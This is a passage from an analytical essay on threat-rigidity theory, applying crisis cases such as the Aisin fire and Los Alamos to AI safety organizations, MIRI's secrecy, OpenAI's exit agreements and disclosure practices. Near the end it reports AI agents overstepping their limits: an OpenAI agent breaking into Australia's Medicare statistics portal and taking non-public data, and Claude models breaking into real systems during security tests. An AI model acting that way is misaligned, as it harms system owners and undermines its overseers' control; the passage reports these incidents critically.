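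| Kayaba | Shock absorbers | Made none itself and used three small prototype specialists | 6 February |

The smallest of Kayaba's specialists had six employees, three of them part-time, and made its own drills. At Toyota, staff made decisions on the spot without necessarily asking their superiors, and at Aisin, accountants and advertising staff helped out in the plants.

Communication was poor at first. Aisin installed 250 extra telephones and 300 mobile phones and still could not handle the calls. On the first evening, Taiho's head of production control heard, wrongly, that Aisin mainly needed help with a different part. The drawings Aisin faxed omitted details that a beginner needed. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton described this kind of overload, but here it did not move decisions up the hierarchy, and firms that could not get an answer from Aisin experimented instead.

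After a few days, information moved better, much of it between the firms helping Aisin. Denso's engineers adapted Aisin's drawings to machining centers and solved one bottleneck after another. Aisin held meetings to pass on what Denso's engineers had learned. The other firms did not have to take the advice, and Taiho rejected five of the six design changes Aisin proposed because they didn't suit its equipment.

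The firms could do all this because they already owned the machining centers, and because Toyota's suppliers had for years exchanged staff and joined study groups to solve production problems. Koritsu Sangyo, with only 320 employees, made the first valve, ahead of Toyota and Denso. Suppliers like Koritsu send junior executives to Aisin for long periods of training, so the company needed little explanation.

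They also had good reasons to help. Most suppliers lost millions of yen each day Toyota's plants stayed shut, and a firm that refused might have lost future orders. Nobody agreed on a price beforehand. Aisin later agreed to repay the firms' direct costs, and Toyota announced that it would give its main suppliers 1 percent of their sales to it for the quarter, a total of over 15 billion yen. Nishiguchi and Beaudet think incentives would not have been enough without the skills, which seems right, since many firms declined because they thought they couldn't make the part.

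Whether this was flexibility depends on what we compare. The firms used new methods, but they used them to restore exactly the old product, and Toyota was expected to go on buying nearly all its valves from Aisin. Taiho ran its emergency production on Toyota's usual just-in-time system, and its managers said they knew no other way to work. Improvising together to solve production problems may well have been these firms' dominant response, the one they had practiced most. If so, they reacted to the fire as threat-rigidity predicts.

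Aisin then tried to turn the improvisation into a procedure. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Toyota Group and the Aisin Fire* describes a guide that the company produced that September, with flow charts, checklists and instructions for setting up an emergency unit. The guide also listed Aisin's mistakes, such as handing out drills that fitted only special machines nobody could find. A guide like this should save time after another fire, but it could do harm if managers followed it in a different kind of crisis.

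### Los Alamos in the summer of 1944

Los Alamos, the secret laboratory in New Mexico that designed and built the first atomic bombs, was working on two designs. In the gun design, an explosive charge would fire one piece of uranium or plutonium into another. In the implosion design, explosives around the material would squeeze it from all sides. According to the Department of Energy, Deke Parsons, the naval officer in charge of ordnance, had given implosion a low priority because the gun looked simple and artillery was familiar. So the laboratory was already relying on a dominant response before anything went wrong.

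In the summer of 1944, measurements showed that plutonium from a reactor contained too much plutonium-240, which would start the nuclear reaction before the gun could bring the two pieces together. On 17 July the laboratory gave up on the plutonium gun. Implosion seemed unlikely to work at the time, but without it the plutonium that the government was producing at great expense at Hanford, in Washington state, would be useless in the war.

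Within weeks J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director, reorganized the laboratory around implosion. He created one division to study its physics and another to develop the explosives, and transferred whole groups of scientists into them. The chemists and physicists who had worked on the plutonium gun soon joined the new program.

Control over this decision was highly concentrated. Oppenheimer reported to General Leslie Groves, who ran the entire bomb project, and the divisions did not vote on their own reorganization. But control over technical questions became more widely shared. Oppenheimer replaced an overworked governing board with two advisory boards, one of them technical. Specialized committees drawn from several divisions gradually took over the technical board's work.

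In March 1945 a small committee took charge of keeping the implosion program on schedule. In April, with time running short, the laboratory narrowed its options again by settling on one implosion design and dropping the rest, although a group at the California Institute of Technology continued a standby program. Dropping the other designs was probably sensible, since a better bomb would have been useless if it came too late.

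### Open inside the fence

The army normally protected secrets by telling people only what they needed for their own task. Many of the scientists had seen this practice obstruct other war research and vigorously opposed it. Hawkins, Truslow and Smith (1961), in *Manhattan District History*, explain that the army compromised by allowing free discussion inside the laboratory in return for stricter barriers around it. This was one reason for choosing such a remote site.

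The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes how severe the barriers were. A fence more than nine feet high, topped with barbed wire, surrounded the technical area, and a second fence enclosed the whole community. From December 1943, censors read personal mail. Until the autumn of 1944, residents could leave the immediate area only in an emergency. Scientists needed both Oppenheimer's authorization and clearance from the security office to visit another laboratory.

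Los Alamos held a weekly internal colloquium on its problems and progress. Regular attendees would get a fairly complete picture of the whole effort, which made the colloquium the greatest risk to security. Groves complained about too much discussion. Oppenheimer replied that the meetings were good for morale, and the two men agreed to admit scientists but not technicians. Speakers sometimes left out figures that would have been valuable to an enemy. According to the Nuclear Museum, even this limited openness was an exception in the bomb project, where most workers knew only their own jobs.

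Isolation made the work harder. Only named representatives could exchange information with the project's laboratory in Chicago, and they could not discuss the design of weapons or of the reactors that made plutonium. During the first summer, estimates of when material would arrive were so vague and contradictory that the governing board said it could not schedule the research. Oppenheimer did not get permission to visit the production plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, until November 1943.

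The barriers also failed to keep the secret. Two scientists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, separately gave the Soviet Union information about the design of the bomb. Openness probably had a drawback too, since free discussion inside the fence may have helped them learn more.

There is little direct evidence that the colloquium brought about the quick change of course in 1944. Hawkins and colleagues describe it less as a source of information than as a way to maintain a sense of common effort. A visit by the mathematician John von Neumann late in 1943 made a clearer difference. He suggested driving the material inward much faster, which would squeeze it more evenly. Oppenheimer was excited by the idea and put the explosives expert George Kistiakowsky to work on implosion. When the plutonium gun failed, the laboratory already had an alternative and people who understood it.

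The laboratory also had a fallback in the uranium gun, which still looked likely to work and which Groves expected to deliver by August 1945. The failure in July was a serious blow to the laboratory's main purpose, but the staff still had good reason to judge their resources sufficient, in the terms of the biopsychosocial model. Nobody measured whether they did judge them so.

### When the old method is impossible

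Aisin's helpers and the scientists at Los Alamos could not go on as before, because the special machines had burned and the plutonium gun could not work. The newspapers could go on as before, because they still had presses, reporters and paying advertisers, and their old methods still suited part of their business. This may explain much of the difference between the cases, since a threat is unlikely to push people back to a method they can no longer use, but three cases are too few to establish it.

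If this is right, a slow threat is more likely to produce rigidity than a sudden disaster, because the old method keeps working for years. The ferry company's boats stayed full until the bridge opened. But the valve makers learned within days whether a new method worked, because Aisin inspected every valve they sent.

Researchers usually explain flexibility by what an organization had before the crisis, starting with slack, or spare resources. Sutcliffe and Vogus include "conceptual slack," meaning that members hold different views of how the work should be done and are willing to question what is happening. The early implosion research at Los Alamos is a good example. It went on in relative obscurity while most of the effort went into the gun design, and without it the laboratory would have had to start from almost nothing in July 1944.

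The fire fits this explanation less well, because Toyota had almost no obvious slack. Its plants were running at full capacity with heavy overtime, and it kept hardly any spare valves. Nishiguchi and Beaudet argue that low stocks help, because any small fault soon stops production and forces people to practice fixing things. But the automakers Isuzu and Suzuki, which had slightly more valves in stock and could switch to models that didn't use them, avoided the disruption altogether. That practice may be useful, but a few extra days of stock were a much simpler protection against this fire.

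Local authority may also explain why some organizations become more flexible in a crisis. Sutcliffe and Vogus favor letting the people who know most make the decisions, and point to aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants as examples. They also cite Alan Meyer's 1982 study of how hospitals dealt with an unexpected doctors' strike. Hospitals where staff had broad skills tended to recover better than those with rigid job descriptions and centralized control.

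Los Alamos shows that central control can also produce change. A single director could move people out of a failed program faster than several division heads could have agreed to do it. In the 1981 model, constriction of control makes the familiar response more likely, but this depends on what the people in control want, and Oppenheimer used his authority to abandon the familiar design. At both Aisin and Los Alamos, a few people set the goal and many worked out how to reach it. This division of work may matter more than whether control was central or local overall.

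Leaders can also act before a crisis arrives. Barnett and Pratt proposed in 2000 that an organization could learn to be flexible through an "autogenic" crisis, one it creates and can therefore control. The ferry owner might have told her crews a year early to plan as if the bridge were already open. They would have had to look for other work for the boats while ticket sales could still pay for trials.

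Staging a crisis to make an organization more flexible is a reasonable idea, but if staff believe in the crisis, it may frighten them as much as a real one. The electronics company that Amabile and Conti studied chose the size and timing of its job cuts, and its employees still became less creative. If staff don't believe in the crisis, they may ignore it, and perhaps the next warning too. Sutcliffe and Vogus object that such proposals accept too readily that a large outside threat must produce rigidity.

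### The improvisers nobody interviewed

Most of these explanations are hard to trust because they come from organizations that recovered. Nishiguchi and Beaudet visited six companies, all of which had taken part in the rescue, and interviewed none of the many firms that declined. Those firms may also have had machining centers, study groups and staff who could decide for themselves. If so, none of these things explains who was able to help.

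The same problem affects the Los Alamos case. If implosion had failed, historians might now describe the reorganization as a desperate gamble that diverted people from a uranium bomb that was almost certain to work. The written record is also biased toward an orderly story. David Hawkins, who wrote the wartime volume of the laboratory's history, had worked there as an administrator. He acknowledged that an official record had to omit many subjective factors, including clashes of opinion, but he did not think the omissions seriously distorted the picture.

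Failed improvisation sometimes gets attention, usually when people die. In 1949 a wildfire trapped a firefighting crew at Mann Gulch in Montana. Their foreman invented an escape on the spot by burning a patch of grass and lying down in the ashes. He survived, but his crew did not follow him, and most of them died. Sutcliffe and Vogus cite Karl Weick's analysis, which partly blames the crew's lack of faith in their leader and in what they could do together. The foreman was as inventive as anyone at Kayaba's six-person supplier, but unlike the supplier, he needed others to trust a new idea within seconds.

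Sutcliffe and Vogus themselves warn that an organization counts as resilient only if it achieved a good outcome despite a serious threat, and that researchers need to define "good outcome" and "serious threat" in advance. Otherwise the theory becomes circular, because researchers call an organization resilient when it survives and then explain its survival by its resilience.

The best remedy is to study every organization that suffered the same shock, regardless of how it fared. Meyer's hospitals come close, since the same strike hit all of them and some coped better than others. A researcher could have studied the fire in a similar way by starting with every firm that Aisin or its customers asked for help, comparing the firms' skills and equipment from before the fire, and then checking which agreed, which produced a usable valve, and which tried and failed.

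## Whether existential-risk framing is a threat of the kind studied

If slow threats are more likely than sudden ones to produce rigidity, AI safety organizations look like good candidates. Their staff mostly expect the danger to unfold over years, and meanwhile nothing forces them to give up their usual methods. But threat-rigidity explains how these organizations behave only if five premises are true:

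1. Staff perceive a threat to their own or their organization's vital interests.
2. This threat affects them in the same way as the threats in the research affected other people.
3. The conditions for tightening in the 1981 model hold, meaning that staff blame an outside source and expect to succeed.
4. The organizations really have restricted information and constricted control.
5. No other explanation fits their behavior as well.

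The argument depends on all five premises. Someone who gives each premise a 70 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument about a 17 percent chance. The first three premises are about what staff believe and how that belief affects them, so we can examine those premises before looking at what the organizations do.

### Do staff feel threatened?

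Anyone who believes that AI may kill everyone, themselves included, is under threat by the 1981 definition. Some prominent people in the field believe this. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) criticizes two publications from 2025 that, in his summary, say superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. They are the scenario *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Because threat depends on belief, it doesn't matter here whether these predictions are right.

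But people can believe something terrible without feeling threatened by it day to day. Most adults accept that they will die, and this rarely affects how they work. So we also need to know whether staff feel threatened.

The best available evidence is a survey of people working on existential risks, animal welfare and the growth of the effective altruism movement. Spencer Greenberg, who runs a website on psychology and decision-making, described his team's results on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organization that advises people on careers addressing large global problems. Between about 60 and 110 people answered each question. Few had signs of clinical anxiety or depression, but most found the work psychologically difficult, and the median respondent reported six problems. The most common were trouble switching off from work (68 percent), imposter syndrome (60 percent), burnout (59 percent),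 guilt (56 percent) and anxiety or worry about work (54 percent).

These numbers are high, but it is hard to say how much of the distress comes from fear of AI. The survey covered several causes, and people who were struggling may have been more likely to answer it. It also had no comparison group. Respondents were mostly aged 25 to 45 with less than ten years in their field, and young people in other competitive jobs also doubt themselves and overwork. Imposter syndrome, which was more common than anxiety, is a fear about one's own ability rather than about existential risk.

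Luisa Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, had also spoken to therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks. Based on what they told her, she described a "chronic, low-grade emergency state" in which people feel that they can't slow down because time is short. This is much closer to what threat-rigidity requires. However, therapists see people who seek help, who are probably more distressed than their colleagues.

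The same beliefs can also be exciting. Rodriguez recalled feeling a high when she first became convinced that existential risks were real, because she had found something important to work on that few people took seriously. The therapists told her this was common. Greenberg added that such ideas can give people's lives meaning and connect them to a community. If so, belief in existential risk could increase cohesion, the main cause of groupthink in Janis's theory, even among people who aren't very afraid.

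Many staff probably feel threatened to some degree. But some may feel challenged instead, and the survey did not ask whether respondents considered their resources sufficient.

### Danger to humanity and danger to the organization

In most studies of firms, the threat is to the firm itself. Amabile and Conti thought the 1981 definition of threat clearly applied to most organizations that cut their workforce, because people there can see harm coming to their own jobs or their employer. Danger to humanity doesn't always coincide with danger to an AI safety organization.

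A hypothetical institute has twelve researchers who look for ways to detect when AI systems deceive their users. In March an AI company releases a system far more capable than anyone at the institute expected. The researchers are alarmed, but the institute benefits. Reporters call, two donors offer money, and twice as many people apply for jobs. In September the institute's main funder decides to support political campaigns instead. The outlook for humanity hasn't changed, but four of the twelve researchers may lose their jobs, and the director starts approving every expense herself.

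The loss of the funder explains the director's behavior in October better than fear of extinction does, though her staff talk about extinction all the time. The loss threatens the organization's survival, it came suddenly, and the tightening followed it.

Good news about AI could threaten the institute too. If researchers elsewhere showed that AI systems were very unlikely to deceive anyone, humanity would be safer, but the institute would lose its purpose and probably its donors. If its staff responded as threat-rigidity predicts, they might pay too little attention to reassuring evidence. Someone who saw extinction as the only threat would instead expect them to miss warnings.

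Commercial and existential threats are harder to separate for an AI company with a safety mission. Anthropic has argued that it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. By that reasoning, a rival that overtakes Anthropic threatens both the company's revenue and humanity's prospects. Staff may sincerely describe a commercial threat as an existential one, and a researcher would struggle to tell which threat had changed their behavior.

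Two events could help separate the effects of fear for funding from those of fear for humanity. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, ending a large source of grants for AI safety. Four months later, OpenAI released GPT-4, which alarmed many people in the field. Only some organizations had depended on FTX money, but all of them heard about GPT-4. If fear for funding leads organizations to centralize control, those that lost grants should have centralized more than the rest that winter. If fear for humanity does, both groups should have centralized in the spring. Meeting notes and spending rules from those months could show which happened.

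### How extinction differs from tear gas and layoffs

The table compares the threats in earlier studies with the two dangers that AI safety organizations face.

| | Threats in earlier studies | Danger to humanity from AI | Danger to an AI safety organization's funding or standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | An hour in experiments, and weeks to a few years in governments and firms | Years, with no agreed end | Usually months |
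| **Surprise** | Often sudden, like a warning about oxygen or an announcement of job cuts | Staff expect it, though particular advances may surprise them | Often sudden, as when a funder withdraws |
| **Personal loss** | Discomfort, embarrassment or a job | The lives of staff and everyone else | Jobs, reputation and the organization itself |
| **Feedback** | Fairly quick in most cases | Very little before it is too late | Quick, because staff can see the accounts |
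| **Source** | Usually outside the group, though sometimes its own failure | Mostly AI developers, which employ some of the staff | Funders, critics, rivals or the organization's own mistakes |
| **Chance of success** | Uncertain but seldom hopeless | Staff disagree widely | Often reasonable, since other funders exist |

The right-hand column is much closer to the earlier studies than the middle one. The potential loss from AI is far greater than any that researchers have studied, but the psychological effect may not be. Students who feared thin air could imagine the headache a physician had just described, whereas extinction is much harder to picture. Rodriguez herself said that the human brain struggles to comprehend it.

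Duration probably matters most. Mithani and Kocoglu (2020), in *Human and organizational responses to extreme threats*, urge managers to distinguish discrete threats from chronic ones. They propose that an organization under extreme threat may freeze (become hypervigilant), flee (exit), fight (grow) or go dormant, depending on its routines and how much slack it has. The theory comes without new data and is based on how individuals respond to mortal danger, so it has the same weakness as the 1981 model, which also drew a parallel between minds and organizations. But under this theory, rigidity is only one of several plausible responses to a threat of this size.

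Hypervigilance fits what the therapists told Rodriguez. She mentioned people who compulsively check news sites and social media for developments. Their information could still be restricted even though they take in more of it, because much of it may be repetition. Greenberg guessed that at least 97 percent of the time, a worrying article only reminds the reader of a danger they already knew about. A researcher at the institute could spend two hours a day reading about AI and still never hear of a new way to detect deception. To tell whether her information had narrowed, we would have to count the kinds of sources and ideas she came across rather than the hours she spent reading.

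Overload is less likely under a threat this long, but how much time people think they have depends on when they expect a catastrophe. Someone who expects it in two years may feel there is time for only one line of research, rather than the several they could try one after another over twenty years.

Charles Hermann expected that governments facing a danger they had anticipated would debate it if they had time and follow an existing plan if they didn't. An AI safety organization whose staff come to expect advanced AI much sooner might likewise move from debating options to doing more of what it already does. It would look rigid, but the cause would be the closer deadline, since the threat would be no larger than before. Researchers could check this by comparing staff who consider the danger equally serious but disagree about when it will arrive.

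The lack of feedback is also a serious difference. The firms that made valves for Aisin knew within days whether their methods worked, while the institute's researchers may never know. If AI systems turn out to be honest in ten years, the cause could be their work, someone else's, or nothing anyone did. An organization in this position could keep a poor method for years without feeling threatened, because no result would force it to reconsider.

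### Evidence from remote and lasting threats

There is less research on slow or distant threats than on sudden ones, and it does not show a consistent narrowing. Bradford Morrison found that heads of government's reasoning was slightly more complex when their country's existence was at stake.

*Language Speaks Louder Than Performance* (Harma, Şeker and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 threats in a preregistered experiment with 2,708 people. A co-author's Psychology Today article, *Threat Isn't One Thing*, explains the idea with an example in which two people each write four sentences about a future where something has gone badly wrong, one about climate change and the other about catching a dangerous illness. The researchers also gave participants reasoning tasks.

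None of the threats significantly impaired performance on the tasks, but they changed how people wrote. Those who considered climate change used more analytical language, with longer sentences that reasoned step by step. Those who considered disease wrote less analytically, and their texts were shorter and more emotional. Worries about money also made the writing more emotional.

Like climate change, AI risk develops slowly, affects everyone, and results from what many people and companies do. If these similarities matter most, thinking about AI risk might make people more analytical. But AI risk also includes the possibility of the reader's own death, which makes it more like the illness.

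The language result may also come from the subject rather than the threat. People usually learn about climate change through explanations of causes and effects, so they may repeat those explanations when they write about it. Computer scores for integrative complexity have the same problem. In the reasoning tasks, a few minutes of imagining a bad future may be too mild a threat to impair anyone's thinking. The study is good evidence that brief reminders of a threat don't generally make people reason worse, but much weaker evidence about someone who has worried about AI every day for five years.

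Critics of existential-risk framing often say that it distracts people from harms AI is already causing. This would be a kind of restriction of information, because one large danger would crowd out attention to smaller ones. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether this happens among the public. According to DIZH, a digital research initiative in Zurich, its three online experiments involved more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw different portrayals of AI's risks, and they remained highly concerned about present problems even after dramatic warnings. Emma Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

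This is fairly strong evidence against the simplest form of the distraction argument. It is weaker evidence about AI safety organizations, because a member of the public can worry about both extinction and biased hiring software, but the institute has only twelve researchers and has to choose what to work on. If it doesn't work on hiring software, its director may have considered the problem carefully and decided that other groups were better placed to address it. Hoes and Gilardi also measured what people worry about, while threat-rigidity is mainly about which options they consider and who decides.

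Colleges that are losing money come closer to an organization under lasting threat. Cameron and Smart (1997), in *Maintaining Effectiveness Amid Downsizing and Decline in Institutions of Higher Education*, surveyed trustees, administrators and department heads at 334 four-year American colleges to examine how a shortage of funds was related to a college's effectiveness and to 12 dysfunctional attributes associated with downsizing. Surveying people at different levels suits a slow threat because they may notice different things. For example, a trustee might think a college was consulting as widely as ever when a department head had not been consulted for a year.

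However, the colleges' problem was money, so they resemble the institute in September more than the institute in March. A similar survey of AI safety organizations could ask board members, directors and researchers how decisions are made and, in separate questions, how worried they are about their funding and about AI. Until someone does this, the claim that fear of extinction affects organizations the way job cuts do rests mostly on analogy.

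### Why deep pessimism should loosen control

The 1981 threat-rigidity model predicts dissent and looser control in groups that expect to lose, so it may contradict the claim that AI safety organizations are rigid because their staff think humanity is doomed.

Ma, Ge and Wang (2021), in *Top Management Team Intrapersonal Functional Diversity and Adaptive Firm Performance*, give a reason to expect a team's confidence, and with it support for leaders, to fall as a threat becomes more severe. Teams become confident mainly by succeeding, and few have ever beaten a severe threat. By this logic, confidence should be lowest when the threat is extinction, since nobody has experience of preventing AI from causing it.

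The supporting evidence is indirect. Ma and colleagues studied 270 Chinese companies in industries that COVID-19 had hit hard. They found that the effect of a chief executive's broad experience on a company's recovery depended on how much power the executive had over other managers, and that this relationship changed with the severity of the threat. They had predicted this, but a similar prediction about the rest of the management team failed. All their data came from a financial database, so they did not measure whether managers had lost confidence or stopped supporting their leaders.

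MIRI is the obvious place to apply the prediction, but what the model predicts there is unclear because it depends on what counts as success. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is conditional. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence because they have very little hope that anyone who builds it soon could make it safe. The model predicts dissent if success means making superintelligence safe, since they expect that to fail. But they and their colleagues may think an international ban has some chance, and if that is the goal, the model predicts that they will unite. The 1981 model has no threshold for how good the chance must be. Before studying how MIRI makes decisions, a researcher would have to ask its staff what they are trying to achieve and how likely they think it is.

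Pessimism might not weaken MIRI's leaders for another reason. In the model, leaders of a failing group lose influence, presumably because members blame them for promising or attempting something that didn't work. The ferry company's owner would have lost her crews' trust when the bridge opened, because she had told them the islanders would stay loyal. But Yudkowsky has warned for many years that efforts to make AI safe would probably fail. Each piece of bad news makes him look more perceptive, and staff may defer to him more as they lose hope. The 1981 model doesn't seem to allow for leaders who gain authority by predicting defeat.

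The source of the threat matters too. Staff at MIRI can blame AI companies, which are outside their organization. A safety researcher at one of those companies may think that her own employer is part of the problem. If so, the model predicts dissent even if she is optimistic, because her group's own conduct is a cause of the threat. Safety teams inside AI companies should therefore have more dissent than equally hopeful independent groups. A large company can contain both reactions, with its executives blaming competitors and its safety team blaming the executives.

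If the model is right, threat-rigidity best explains tightening at independent organizations that think they have a good chance. It explains tightening less well the more hopeless the staff are. If a despairing organization turned out to be secretive, for example, we would need another explanation, such as a fear that its research could help someone build a dangerous system.

Pessimism could still make an organization look more uniform if the doubters leave. In Greenberg's survey, 45 percent of respondents had considered leaving or cutting back their work because of its psychological difficulties. Suppose five of the institute's twelve researchers lose faith in its plan, and four of them resign. The share of doubters falls from 42 percent to about 13 percent (one of the remaining eight), although nobody persuaded or pressured them. Someone who surveyed the institute before and after might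 conclude that threat had made its staff agree more, unless she also interviewed the four who left.

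## Secrecy and concentrated control in AI safety organizations

Some AI safety organizations have kept research, criticism or accidents private, and some have left important decisions to very few people. Threat-rigidity can explain these practices only where they followed a rise in perceived threat.

Secrecy differs somewhat from restriction of information, which concerns what decision-makers take in. If the hypothetical institute with twelve researchers stopped publishing, its staff could still read everyone else's papers. The harm would come later, because outsiders couldn't point out mistakes in work they hadn't seen. Secrecy is therefore evidence of rigidity mainly when it cuts off criticism or keeps insiders from learning something they need to know.

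### MIRI's private research

Secrecy is easier to interpret at a non-profit, which has no product to protect. In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private unless it specifically decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular safety benefit. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, explained the policy in *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018). Several colleagues helped him write the post, and he presented the policy as the organization's decision.

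One reason was that publishing might help someone build dangerous AI sooner. Soares compared two kinds of mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks how large the error in a calculation could be and doesn't make computers faster, so a safety result like it would be harmless. Probability theory alone can't recognize a cat in a photograph, but it was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. Soares thought it was very hard to predict which kind of result MIRI would find.

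He also said that MIRI was in a hurry, and that explaining half-formed ideas took time and helped few people. Worse, researchers were avoiding whole lines of thought because they hadn't yet checked whether the results might be dangerous. When MIRI held retreats where everyone knew the ideas would stay private, researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely. If they were right, secrecy toward outsiders increased the number of ideas inside MIRI, much as the fence at Los Alamos allowed free discussion inside it. The only evidence for this is the researchers' own impressions.

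Perceived danger to humanity had risen before the announcement. Soares wrote that many of his colleagues were somewhat alarmed by the speed of progress in machine learning. But MIRI itself was more secure, because it had just had a good year for donations. Soares expected the policy to make it harder to recruit researchers, raise money and get scientific feedback, and said these drawbacks were why MIRI hadn't adopted it years earlier. Fear for MIRI's survival therefore doesn't explain the policy well, since it would have been a reason to publish more.

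MIRI was also cautious before this alarm. Anna Salamon, a board member whom Soares quotes, recalled that MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to check that an earlier theory, logical induction, was safe to release. The 2018 policy made an existing habit the default. Alarm may have strengthened that habit but probably didn't create it.

Soares's argument suggests a way to tell whether staff supported secrecy out of fear or out of concern that publishing would help AI developers. He pointed out that this risk matters less if advanced AI is very close, because new theory would have little time to influence developers. Staff who mainly worried about that risk should therefore have supported secrecy more if they thought advanced AI was far away, while staff who were afraid or in a hurry should have supported it more if they thought it was near. MIRI's researchers disagreed about how long they had, so someone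 could have tested this by asking them when they expected advanced AI and how strongly they supported secrecy.

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that public communication and policy change had become the organization's top priority. MIRI had grown more pessimistic about anyone solving the technical problem in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development. This shift in priorities contradicts a simple version of threat-rigidity, which predicts that an organization will withdraw as its outlook worsens.

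This is only moderate evidence against the hypothesis. An organization can campaign publicly while keeping its research private, and the new priority doesn't mean that MIRI released the research it had withheld. Its research agenda had also changed, so it may have had less to withhold. Talking to the public brings in outside criticism only if someone at MIRI listens to the replies.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

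Commercial reasons for secrecy don't fully explain what OpenAI asked of departing employees. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that people leaving the company risked losing equity they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticize it or reveal that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, refused to sign.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had not known about the threat to take back equity and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents containing such terms, including some documents that Altman and other executives had signed. Within days, OpenAI said it would drop the terms and began releasing former employees from them.

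A confidentiality agreement is enough to protect trade secrets, but a promise not to criticize the company also covers opinions that anyone could form from public information. Concern for the company's reputation explains that promise better than trade secrets do, and so does legal habit, since many employers put similar terms in severance agreements. Threatening to take away equity that people had already earned is much less common.

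There is little sign that a new threat preceded the documents. Some date from April 2023, soon after ChatGPT made OpenAI famous and seven months before the board crisis. Executives may already have been worried about leaks or rivals, but showing that would require their messages from the time.

The agreements could still have restricted information. People who have just left a company often know its problems well and no longer have to please a manager. If they stay silent, directors and regulators lose a good way to learn about those problems.

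On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbade criticism about risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and to protect people who went public after other channels had failed. But the signatories accepted that companies could protect trade secrets, so a company concerned only with trade secrets could have agreed to most of the letter.

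In September 2025, California passed a law protecting some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. The law made part of what the letter's signatories wanted less dependent on companies' goodwill, though the letter may not have led to the law.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the aftermath from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

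| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing old agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that its website has the flaw |
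| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |

Services Australia heard nothing about the breach for 83 days. OpenAI may not have known about it for up to 54 of those days, but it then waited at least 29 more to disclose it. The prime minister complained that the disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

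According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had waited to speak to the affected organizations because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He admitted that this was a mistake and said it was better to tell people early, even with partial information. A week earlier, OpenAI had apologized for the breach and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

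Kwon's explanation is plausible, but legal risk could have produced the same delay. Australia is considering whether the breach broke its laws, and a company facing that question has good reason to establish the facts before admitting anything. It is harder to argue that OpenAI meant to hide the breach for good, because Kwon agreed that it might have gone undiscovered without the company's email.

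The way OpenAI sent the news looks more like a dominant response. It described a "security vulnerability" and wrote to an address where the public can report flaws, as an outside researcher might after finding a bug. That routine makes sense for reporting bugs, but much less sense for a company whose own agent has broken in. Still, OpenAI might have used it even if nobody there had felt threatened.

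Some delay is normal in any large organization. Services Australia had not caused the breach and had far less to hide, but its checks and reporting lines also slowed the news, which took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

OpenAI's search for other incidents is evidence against restriction of information. The company found the Medicare breach while reviewing billions of agent runs. It later said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar cases, and Information Age reports that it had notified more than 100 organizations by October. So OpenAI gathered much more information about its own failures after the danger became clear, although it was slow to pass some of it on.

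OpenAI and Anthropic also published reports of such failures. By 16 October, OpenAI had described 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the models' behavior misaligned, meaning they had acted in ways their developers did not intend.

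These reports do not fit well with the idea that frightened companies simply stop talking. But the companies chose what to include, and publishing lets a company explain an incident in its own words before a victim does. Both companies told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome a legal duty to report, which would make the delays easier to study. If OpenAI took about a month to notify every victim, the cause was probably its usual procedure, but threat would be a better explanation if the delays grew whenever the company came under public attack.

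### Altman's removal and return

Four of OpenAI's six directors voted to fire Altman on 17 November 2023, and the board said that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, though people outside OpenAI often describe it as a fight over AI safety. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. If that is right, a growing fear of AI did not cause the firing. Stokel-Walker notes that people still dispute what happened, and OpenAI released only a summary of the review.

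Information had apparently stopped reaching the board well before the crisis. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, later said they had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. By her account, poor information helped cause the crisis, as it may have at the technology company that Halinski and colleagues studied.

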